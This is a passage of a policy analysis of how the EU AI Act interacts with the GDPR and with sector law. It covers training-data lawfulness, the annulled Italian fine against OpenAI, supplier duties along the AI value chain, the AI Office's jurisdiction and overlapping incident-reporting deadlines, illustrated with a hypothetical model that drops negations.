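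Copying also carries over mistakes. If the office's data protection staff never considered dropped negations, neither document will cover them. The office must send the results of the fundamental rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, but it normally consults the data protection authority only if a high risk remains despite its safeguards. The market surveillance authority should be suspicious of an assessment made up almost entirely of cross-references, particularly on human oversight and complaints.

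### When a model's training was unlawful

Developers train general-purpose models on huge amounts of text, much of it about identifiable people. The AI Act does not determine whether this is lawful, because Article 2(7) leaves that to the GDPR. Hacker's 2024 study found no clear rules on reusing personal data for training, according to heise online's *AI regulation*. The EDPB gave its view in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish data protection authority's request.

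Developers often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require people's consent. The EDPB accepted that they can do so if they pass three tests. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and people's own interests must not outweigh it. The last test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Somebody who posts about an illness in a small online forum may not expect a company to train a model on the post. Safeguards, such as an easy way to object, can help the developer pass this test.

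The EDPB also concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. A developer who claims that its model is anonymous must show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The authorities assess each claim case by case.

The effect of unlawful training on a firm that builds on a model, such as a bank, depends largely on whether the model is anonymous. If it is, the developer's breach does not make later use unlawful, and the bank only has to handle its own applicants' data lawfully.

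If the model still contains personal data, the bank should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB suggests looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The check should be more thorough where the risks to people are greater. A bank that ignored a published decision against the developer would find it hard to show that its own use was lawful.

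The firms could also lose the model. Authorities can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself. If an authority ordered the company with the faulty model to delete it, all its customers would need a replacement. The hospital supplier would have to repeat its tests, and the robot maker might need a new approval. The notified body that approved the diagnosis software probably would not have warned the supplier, because it checks the supplier's records of where its data came from but does not rule on whether the model's developer complied with the GDPR.

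Published decisions offer firms little help with these checks. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes continued work on how large technology firms based in Ireland train generative models. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the commission made Meta and LinkedIn improve their transparency, use less data and protect minors better, but it has not found either company's training compliant. The commission has also opened an inquiry into how X trained Grok on users' posts.

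Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI's initial training of ChatGPT broke their privacy laws, and OpenAI agreed to limit the personal data it uses for new models, according to MLex's *OpenAI reaches deal with Canadian regulators to limit private data* (2026). A European bank that builds on OpenAI's models should know about this finding, although it does not settle what the GDPR requires.

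### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was regulating a general-purpose AI product while the AI Act was still a draft. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports, and on 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data (Chiara, 2025).

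OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended the order but required changes, including a public campaign on how ChatGPT uses personal data. The service returned about a month after the ban. The Garante could act this quickly because it did not need to classify ChatGPT by risk or wait for technical standards. Unlike most sector supervisors, it also had power over the developer. But it could act only on matters connected with personal data, so it could not have ordered a general test for dropped negations.

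The penalty took far longer. The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and adopted its decision on 2 November 2024, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), this was the first GDPR fine for generative AI.

The Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it of the data breach and had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy information, its lack of age checks and its failure to run the campaign ordered in 2023. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and told ABC News that it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period (*Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*).

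OpenAI won in court on a point unrelated to AI. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had brought its charges. The Garante referred the violations it thought were continuing to the Irish authority and kept those it considered finished.

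On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The court found no legal basis for an exception for breaches that had already ended, and objected that such an exception would require judges to examine the alleged breaches before deciding who had jurisdiction. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

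Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, criticise the judgment for not explaining how the Irish authority could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If the Irish authority cannot punish that conduct, no authority can. They give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU base. If DeepSeek opened one a month before the first fine, all the pending cases would collapse.

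The court's rule is at least easy to apply, and it prevents two authorities from claiming the same case. The 2019 opinion also says the new lead authority continues the proceedings, which suggests Ireland can deal with earlier conduct. But the opinion is not binding, and Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm wrote in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (June 2026) that the merits were still open and would presumably pass to the Irish authority. That transfer may not produce a ruling, as an earlier complaint shows. A person complained about OpenAI to the Dutch authority in October 2023, the file went to Ireland in April 2024, and the Data Protection Commission (2025) recorded an amicable settlement in May 2025. A settlement can satisfy the complainant without establishing whether the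 company's training was lawful.

The annulment creates a problem for firms that follow the EDPB's advice to look for past findings. In early 2025, a bank would have found the Garante's decision that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training. That decision is no longer valid, and the Garante has removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). But the bank should not treat the annulment as evidence that the training was lawful.

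The judgment leaves the Garante's quickest power in place, because the GDPR lets any national authority take urgent temporary measures. The Garante used an emergency order again in January 2025 to block DeepSeek. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante has also fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000.

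Legislators can avoid this kind of collapse by specifying when jurisdiction becomes fixed, for instance when an authority brings formal charges. The AI Act could have a similar problem because the AI Office's exclusive jurisdiction over an AI system depends partly on whether the same corporate group developed the system and its model, and a company could sell one of them during an investigation.

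### Sharing documents and writing joint guidelines

A data protection authority that wants documents a firm has prepared under the amended AI Act must request them from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The EDPB and EDPS had warned that going through another authority could be less efficient, and wanted the market surveillance authority only to pass on requests, without judging whether they were necessary. The Omnibus's preamble confirms that data protection authorities can still use their own powers to demand information directly from firms. They also have a general duty to cooperate with other regulators, which the Court of Justice developed in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about a competition authority that examined GDPR compliance.

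The EDPB and the European Commission have been working on joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. In their January 2026 opinion, the EDPB and EDPS said the guidelines would come out later that year. Guidelines cannot change either law, but they could explain when sensitive data is strictly necessary for a bias test, which parts of an impact assessment an office can reuse, and how thoroughly a bank must check a model's training.

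The GDPR may itself change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate law that would amend it, including a provision on relying on legitimate interest to develop AI. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the EDPS raised serious concerns about parts of the proposal in February 2026. If legislators adopt the provision on legitimate interest, the EDPB will have to revisit its advice to developers in Opinion 28/2024 and any guidelines that rely on that advice.

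## Reaching the supplier of a general-purpose model

Italy's data protection authority could act against OpenAI because OpenAI itself used personal data. Inspectors of medical devices, machinery and lending rarely have similar authority over the supplier of a faulty model, because the supplier makes no devices or machines and lends no money. They can question the supplier's customers, but the twenty-jurisdiction study found that sector rules seldom let them question the supplier itself.

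### Why these models strain product law

Product law starts from a product's purpose, because that determines what an assessor should test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is harder to decide what to test in a general-purpose model. The developer of a model that predicts loan defaults trains it on past loans and keeps some back for testing. An assessor can repeat the test, knowing what the model should predict and what information it will receive. A general-purpose language model learns mainly by predicting missing words, so there is no single task to test it on. Developers use collections of exam-like questions, but the scores are often a poor guide to real work. A high score for reading comprehension would not show the hospital supplier how often the model drops a "no" from a doctor's hurried notes.

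The supplier therefore has to test its own software, but it may not be able to examine the model it bought, because many developers keep their models on their own servers, where customers send in text and get answers back. The hospital supplier can count the wrong answers, but it cannot inspect the trained network or check whether the training data included medical notes. If its test notes contain only short sentences, it may never learn that the model fails mostly on long ones.

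Updates add another difficulty. Suppose the developer releases a new version that writes shorter answers, and the share of negations it omits rises from 1% to 3%. The diagnosis software, the scoring tool and the robot arm could all get worse on the same day, although their makers changed nothing. Some developers let customers stay on an older version, but usually only until they retire it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on "substantial modification", the kind of change that can require a new assessment. A manufacturer needs to know whether its supplier's change counts.

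Updates can also help, since one good update could repair all three products at once.

### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues argue that the law should generally regulate what people do with AI and the consequences, not the model. Systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model may score borrowers, but it may also write children's stories, which could contain unsuitable content, or computer code, which could have security flaws. A rule that covers the model in all these uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. Legislators then have little to base rules on except technical features, such as the amount of computation used in training, and their rules become "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

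Computation is easy to measure but only roughly indicates danger. A computation threshold can miss a small model that spreads misinformation and catch a large one that simulates the climate. Firms can also design models to stay below it. Wang and colleagues compare this to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which covered crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random and may be no safer.

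One proposal is to trace the "risk chain", the steps that lead to a harm, and strengthen the steps that can stop it. For example, somebody who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, so controls on biological materials can work whichever model the instructions came from.

The bank's chain is shorter. If lending rules required a loan officer to read the applicant's letter before refusing a loan, the officer could catch the missing "no" without anyone changing the model.

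### The case for correcting the model

Making the loan officer read the letter would protect the bank's applicants but leave the fault in the diagnosis software and the robot arm. Suppose 300 firms build products on the model, and each spends €20,000 finding the dropped negations and working around them. Together they spend €6 million, and any firm that never notices the fault stays exposed. The developer might spend €500,000 to correct it for everyone. These figures are invented, but each additional customer adds to the total cost of working around the fault and not to the cost of correcting the model.

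The case for rules on models is stronger when the models have dangerous capabilities. Someone who uses a model to help design a pathogen is unlikely to be a customer of any firm that a bank or device regulator supervises. The developers who train the model and decide whether to release it can most easily remove the capability.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They would allow rules based on a model's technical features if three conditions hold: rules on uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rules do more good than harm. Their main example is catastrophic risks. Solon Barocas, one of the four authors, works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft could gain from lighter rules on models, but the paper does not excuse developers, who are few, have great market power and control what they release.

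The dropped negations fall between the two positions. They are not catastrophic, so they probably would not justify a rule on the model under these conditions, but the developer can correct them far more easily than its customers can. A duty to answer customers' questions about a particular use would help, and it would not be shallow, because the use would determine what the developer has to disclose.

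*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also divides duties along the supply chain, using principles that include control and foreseeability. The developer controls the training, while the hospital supplier can foresee what a doctor will do with a false medical history. The EU AI Act contains some duties of this kind, as well as duties on models.

### What the developer has to disclose

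Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare one set of documents for authorities and another for firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must offer the second set to those firms without waiting for a request. This set covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data.

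According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documents for customers must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. The developer should therefore disclose the dropped negations if it knows about them. But Article 53 does not require a model to be accurate, so a developer could disclose the fault and still sell the model without violating the article.

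The documents customers receive may also lack detail. Article 53 expressly includes test results only in the documents for authorities, and the minimum list for customers in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* omits them. The hospital supplier might learn that the model has trouble with negations but not how often it gets them wrong.

The duty to inform customers also has exceptions. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CERRE (2025) adds that developers of models without systemic risk have no post-release monitoring duties comparable to those for high-risk systems. Without monitoring, such a developer might have little to disclose.

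### When a customer becomes the provider

A firm that adapts a model can become the provider of a model, the provider of a high-risk AI system, or both. It rarely becomes a model provider, because under the Commission's guidelines the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the faulty model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the hospital supplier would become a model provider only if it used more than 10^24 to retrain the model on medical notes, far more than such work normally needs. Even then, it would only have to document its own changes.

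According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a customer can also become a model's provider by selling a product that contains the model in the EU, if the developer is outside the EU and has explicitly excluded use there. A robot maker that builds such a model into an arm and sells the arm in the EU would become the model's provider.

Becoming the provider of a high-risk system is much easier. Under Article 25, a firm becomes one if it puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A manufacturer that sells a Section A product under its own name is also the provider of any high-risk safety component inside it.

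Suppose a hospital buys a general chatbot and tells its doctors to use it to decide which emergency patients to see first. Because the hospital has changed the chatbot's purpose, it takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, even though it knows far less than the original provider about how the system works. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system.

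### When suppliers have to help

Article 25(2) is meant to close that knowledge gap by requiring the original provider to cooperate closely with the hospital. The July 2026 amendments specify that this includes sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing, where relevant. The hospital could ask whether the chatbot drops negations and test for this itself.

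The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a company that sells software for drafting emails. But under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a general-purpose system may count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses. Providers therefore have an incentive to exclude such uses, because one clear statement can both keep the system out of the high-risk class and release them from helping a hospital that ignores it.

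Under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that many providers advertise their systems for recruitment and public sector decisions, so such an exclusion may not protect them. But these guidelines concern classification, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25. The same test would make sense there, because otherwise a provider could advertise to hospitals and then refuse to answer their questions.

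Article 25(4) is more useful to the hospital supplier and the bank, which build their own systems on a model they bought. Each must agree in writing with the developer on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply fully with the Act, and there is no opt-out. In July 2026 legislators added the words "AI model" to this paragraph, which makes clear that it covers model developers. They also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

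Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that suppliers should also be able to avoid the duty to make a written agreement under Article 25(4), because they may not know that their product is used in a high-risk system. For example, an AI agent may consult a search engine while it works, and the agent's provider can hardly negotiate a written agreement with the search company. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it.

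The point about search engines is reasonable, but the case for letting model developers out of the duty is weaker. The legislators amended Article 25(2) and Article 25(4) at the same time and kept an opt-out only in Article 25(2), which suggests they did not want one in Article 25(4). Schnurr's paper is part of a CERRE series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which would benefit from a narrower duty.

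The dispute matters if the hospital supplier rents the model through a cloud company, because it then has a contract with the cloud company but not with the developer. Schnurr proposes passing questions along the existing contracts, so the supplier would ask the cloud company, which would ask the developer. This saves the supplier from tracking down every company involved. But Article 25(4) does not specify what the developer owes the cloud company, so the answer would depend on a private contract that the supplier has never seen.

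Schnurr also explains that a developer has to answer a customer's question only if the information is necessary for one of the customer's specific duties under the Act. The customer can reasonably ask for more when the model has a large effect on the product's risks. The hospital supplier should be able to get the error rate on negated sentences, because it has to show that its software is accurate, but probably not all the training data.

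Developers of open-source models are usually exempt from Article 53's requirement to give customers documents, but Article 25(4) excludes general-purpose models from its open-source exemption. A developer that lets anyone download a model would therefore need a written agreement with a hospital supplier it may not know about. The AI Office can publish voluntary contract terms, and attaching standard terms to the download might be the only practical way to make such an agreement.

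None of this helps customers yet, because Article 25 takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties. Until then, they have only Article 53 and whatever terms they can negotiate.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand their documents and test a model, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can impose fines and request changes or, in serious cases, the model's withdrawal. Firms that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if they think its developer has broken the rules.

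The AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the duties in the Act's chapter on models, so it cannot demand that every model perform well. It could more easily act against the developer for concealing the dropped negations than for failing to correct them. If the model carries systemic risk, the AI Office could argue that a fault in thousands of products is such a risk, but that argument would be weak for an ordinary reading error.

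The AI Office is also the market surveillance authority for certain AI systems, and the amended Act gives it broader powers in that role. It can enter a firm's premises, copy and seal records, and question staff. The chapter on models contains no similar right of entry. The AI Office could therefore inspect a developer's premises because of a CV-sorting tool the developer built on its own model, but not merely because the same model is failing in another company's medical software.

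The amended Act requires that the AI Office have adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the ordinary EU budget.

### Who supervises the finished product

The AI Office's role as a market surveillance authority depends mainly on who built the system. Under amended Article 75(1), it has sole charge under the Act when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. The Commission had proposed covering only systems from the model's own provider. As Cuatrecasas explains, the final text follows the Council in covering the whole group, so a developer cannot avoid the AI Office by putting its products in a subsidiary.

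There are four exceptions:

- AI systems related to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, machinery and toys
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and supervised financial institutions, where sector authorities enforce the Act
- systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office supervises the model in all of these cases, but a national authority supervises the system. The table shows this division for several products built on the faulty model.

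| System | Who built it | Who supervises the system under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting tool | The model's developer | AI Office |
| CV-sorting tool | An independent software firm | National market surveillance authority |
| Diagnosis software | The model's developer | National device authority |
| Credit-scoring tool for a bank | The model's developer | AI Office for the developer, financial supervisor for the bank |
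| Credit-scoring tool | The bank | Financial supervisor |

The two CV-sorting tools could be nearly identical, but a rejected job applicant would have to complain to a different authority depending on which tool was used. There is a good reason for this. If the same developer built the model and the tool, one authority can trace a mistake in sorting a CV back to the model's training without asking another authority for documents. If an independent firm built the tool, the firm's national authority is closer to it and probably speaks its language.

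The exceptions are harder to justify on the basis of expertise in models, since they split supervision of the model from supervision of the system in some of the areas where mistakes are most dangerous. The preamble explains that these areas may already have specific supervision. That is sensible for diagnosis software, because an AI Office official is unlikely to know which drugs are dangerous for a patient with heart disease. But the device authority is just as unlikely to know why a model drops negations, so the two authorities have to share information.

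Article 75(3) lets authorities obtain information from a model's developer through the AI Office. Suppose the device authority is investigating the diagnosis software, and the developer will not hand over its tests on negated sentences. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get them and cannot finish its investigation without them, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The authority can use the results to order the hospital supplier to correct or withdraw the software, but Article 75(3) gives it no power to make the developer correct the model.

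If a national authority suspects a breach by a firm that only the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must reply within four months, but it can decline if it gives reasons.

The AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. The four exceptions apply only to the rule on developers and their own models, so on a literal reading, the AI Office would enforce the AI Act for a diagnostic chatbot inside a very large search engine. The national device authority would still enforce device law, and both would judge the same answers to patients.

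### Why the robot maker is worse off

The robot maker has less help than the hospital supplier, because Article 25 does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery and the Commission does not have to copy it into the new machinery rules.

The Commission could try to fill the gap, since the European Union's Omnibus requires it to ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act. But it can only add health and safety requirements to an annex of the Machinery Regulation, and these bind the companies that make machinery. It could require the robot maker to obtain test results from its model supplier, but it would struggle to use the annex to make the supplier provide them. The Machinery Regulation does cover software sold separately as a safety component, but only if the software is meant to perform a safety function, and a general-purpose model is not.

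The robot maker would still receive the developer's documents under Article 53. But the part of that article about helping customers meet their duties covers only duties under the AI Act, while the robot maker's main duties will be in machinery law. The developer does not have to provide these documents if the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk.

The machinery inspector cannot use the 30-day procedure to get information about the model either, because Article 75(3) does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The developer must cooperate with national authorities when they use their powers under the AI Act, but the inspector would be using powers under machinery law.

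There is therefore a gap. A large robot maker may be able to negotiate the help that Article 25(4) would have given it, but a small one probably cannot. Legislators could close the gap by adding Articles 25(4) and 75(3) to the short list of provisions that still apply to Section B products. Meanwhile, the AI Office could write its voluntary contract terms so that machine makers can use them too.

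### What American and British regulators can demand

Sector regulators in the United States and Britain mostly reach model suppliers through the firms that buy from them. The FDA, for example, requires device manufacturers to check and control their suppliers, but its quality rules do not apply to companies that make only components. If a model's developer refuses to answer questions, the FDA can reject the device that uses the model, but it has no general power to make the developer explain the model.

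A supplier can protect its trade secrets by sending confidential technical information directly to the FDA in a "master file". A manufacturer with the supplier's permission can then refer to the file in its own application, which lets FDA reviewers read the file without showing it to the manufacturer. A model developer could use a master file to tell the FDA how it trained and tested a model without revealing this to customers.

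Schnurr suggests a similar arrangement for the EU, in which developers would give sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party. He points out that Article 25(4) does not currently provide a separate legal basis for this, because it requires the developer to give the information to its customer. The American system avoids that problem because it is voluntary, but a developer can therefore decline to file anything.

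American banking agencies have a more direct power under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks as if the bank were doing the work itself. These services include sorting cheques, bookkeeping, and statistical and similar work. Reading letters from applicants' previous banks sounds like clerical work of this kind, but it is less clear that the law covers a developer who only sells access to a general-purpose model. The agencies' 2026 guidance on models leaves the bank to find out what it needs to know.

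Since January 2025, Britain's financial regulators have had rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the regulators can demand information from it and order it to act, without going through a bank. But the Treasury had not designated any company when the House of Commons Treasury Committee looked at AI in finance in January 2026.

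The British rules are also mainly about disruption. They would suit a model outage that leaves ten banks unable to process loans. A model that runs without interruption but changes "no missed payments" to "missed payments" causes no disruption, so the regulators might have to interpret the rules broadly to cover it.

For the robot arm, an American regulator may have no authority over the model's supplier before an accident. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets safety duties for employers, not for companies that sell them machines or models. An injured worker could sue the developer, but under the "component parts doctrine" the supplier of a part is liable only in certain cases, for instance if the part was defective or the supplier substantially helped build it into the product. Wang and colleagues warn that this doctrine works badly once somebody adapts a model, because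 nobody can cleanly separate the original part from the finished product. A court would have to work out what each firm had changed and which change caused the injury, which would be slow and expensive.

### What California's SB 53 adds

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, avoids the problem of reaching developers because it applies to them directly. A developer that releases a new model above the law's computation threshold must publish information including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

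The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of several listed ways, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the faulty model harmed one patient in each of 100 hospitals, the harm would not count, because the incidents are separate and misreading a medical note is not on the list.

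SB 53 is therefore of little use to the hospital supplier, the bank or their regulators. Under it, they might learn that the developer advises against medical use, but they have no right to obtain test results or technical help.

Regulating the supplier adds oversight of dangers that no device, bank or factory inspector covers. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical features for these dangers, although the computation threshold will still need updating as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. They criticised SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, because it relied on developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, without knowing how people would use it. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their methods and follow them, so outsiders can at least see whether a method ignores how people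 will use the model.

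## Handling incidents, joint investigations and double fines

Authorities that share jurisdiction also have to handle the same cases. Suppose that in late 2028, after all the AI duties have started, the developer releases an update that makes its model omit words such as "not" more often. Within a week, the diagnosis software records a heart condition that a patient never had, a doctor withholds a drug because of it, and the patient becomes seriously ill. The bank refuses 12 applicants who had always paid on time. The robot arm moves when a worker says "do not move", and crushes the worker's hand.

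After an incident, each firm has to work out whom to tell and how quickly. The authorities then have to decide who investigates and whether more than one of them can impose a fine.

### Four sets of deadlines

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those do not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

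The table compares the time limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* with those in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the financial resilience law DORA and the GDPR.

| Law | Event to report | Latest time for the report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving high-risk AI | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 if somebody dies, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority |
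| MDR, Article 87 | Serious incident involving a device | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority |
| DORA | Major IT incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major and 24 hours after becoming aware, with an update 72 hours after the first notice and a final report a month after the update | Financial supervisor |
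| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under the AI Act, for example, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

A bank can face three of these regimes at once. Suppose it discovers at 9:00 on a Monday that an intruder has copied applicants' letters and changed the scoring tool's instructions so that the tool refuses people from one ethnic minority. At 15:00 the bank classifies the incident as major. It must send its financial supervisor a first notice by 19:00 that day and an update by 19:00 on Thursday. It must also notify the data protection authority by 9:00 on Thursday. Its AI Act report is due on the Tuesday 15 days after the discovery.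 The financial supervisor will usually receive that report too, because it also enforces the Act for banks.

Without the intruder, the bank might not have to report anything. The GDPR requires a report only after a breach of security, and a model misreading a letter is not one. DORA also concerns incidents that compromise the security of a firm's systems, and 12 refused loans would hardly count as a major one. The AI Act would require a report if the refusals broke a law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on ethnic discrimination, but the bank would first have to notice that the 12 applicants had something in common. Schwab and colleagues described this weakness of borrowed triggers.

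### Where the AI Act cuts its own duty

Two paragraphs of Article 73 of the AI Act spare firms from reporting the same harm twice. Under paragraph 10, the only incidents that the maker of a medical device must report under the Act are breaches of fundamental rights. The hospital supplier therefore reports the patient's illness once, to the device authority, within ten days. It would report the incorrect drug-abuse flags, which may be discriminatory, under the AI Act within 15 days. The authority that received that report would have to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

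Paragraph 9 likewise limits reporting to breaches of fundamental rights for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. It is debatable whether DORA's duty is equivalent, since its trigger is so different. The answer matters little for credit scoring, because a bank's tool is unlikely to kill anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. Its serious incidents will mostly be breaches of fundamental rights, which the bank must report either way.

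The cut in reporting could make harmful patterns harder for authorities to spot. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as partly an early warning system for such patterns. National authorities must immediately pass every serious incident they receive under the Act to the Commission. But the patient's illness is reported under the medical device rules, so it may never reach the officials who supervise the model. Article 73 also does not apply to the robot arm, and nothing requires incident reports under the new machinery rules to reach the AI Office.

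The developer may not have to report either. The Act's incident-reporting duty for models covers only those with systemic risk, and the faulty model is probably too small to qualify. Three authorities could therefore each hold one report about the same update without knowing about the other two. Legislators could keep the single report and require the device and machinery authorities to copy it to the AI Office when a general-purpose model was involved. The firm would only have to add the model's name and version.

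Hospitals and banks that only use an AI system, which the Act calls deployers, have to tell its provider about a serious incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours. A hospital should therefore record when it first tried to contact the provider.

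### Keeping the evidence

Correcting a fault after an incident can destroy evidence of its cause. Under Article 73(6), the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

This works for software that the hospital supplier controls. But the supplier rents its model, and the developer could release a corrected version the next morning without knowing that anyone was hurt. The faulty version might then be gone before an inspector could test it. Article 73(6) binds the provider of the high-risk system, not the developer of the model inside it. The supplier should therefore use the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires to make the developer keep old versions for a fixed period. The supplier should also save the patient's notes and the software's output so that an inspector can repeat the test.

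### The dispute over a single reporting point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run. A firm would report once, and the portal would send the report to the right authorities. CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus* lists the laws the portal would cover as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the EU's digital identity rules and its directive on the resilience of critical organisations. The proposal would also require firms to report a data breach only if it was likely to create a high risk for people, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*.

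Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* noted that the portal did not yet include AI incidents under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) asked legislators to add them, along with a single template and consistent deadlines. The template and deadlines would probably help firms more than the portal. The law firm Alston & Bird explained in March 2026 that the portal would change how firms report, but not what they must report or when. The bank in the example above would use one website but still have to meet several deadlines.

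France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that firms trust their national cybersecurity teams, which take their reports and also help them recover. They also argued that most firms operate in only one or a few countries, so an EU portal would add a layer for them. It would also, they said, gather information about the weaknesses of companies and public bodies from 27 countries in one place, making it an attractive target. The governments preferred an ENISA website that shows firms where to report and stores nothing.

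They largely prevailed in the Council. Its position of 21 October 2026 would replace the EU portal with one entry point in each member state and an EU information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The Council also wants notifications to be more harmonised, including cross-border ones (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so firms still have to report separately.

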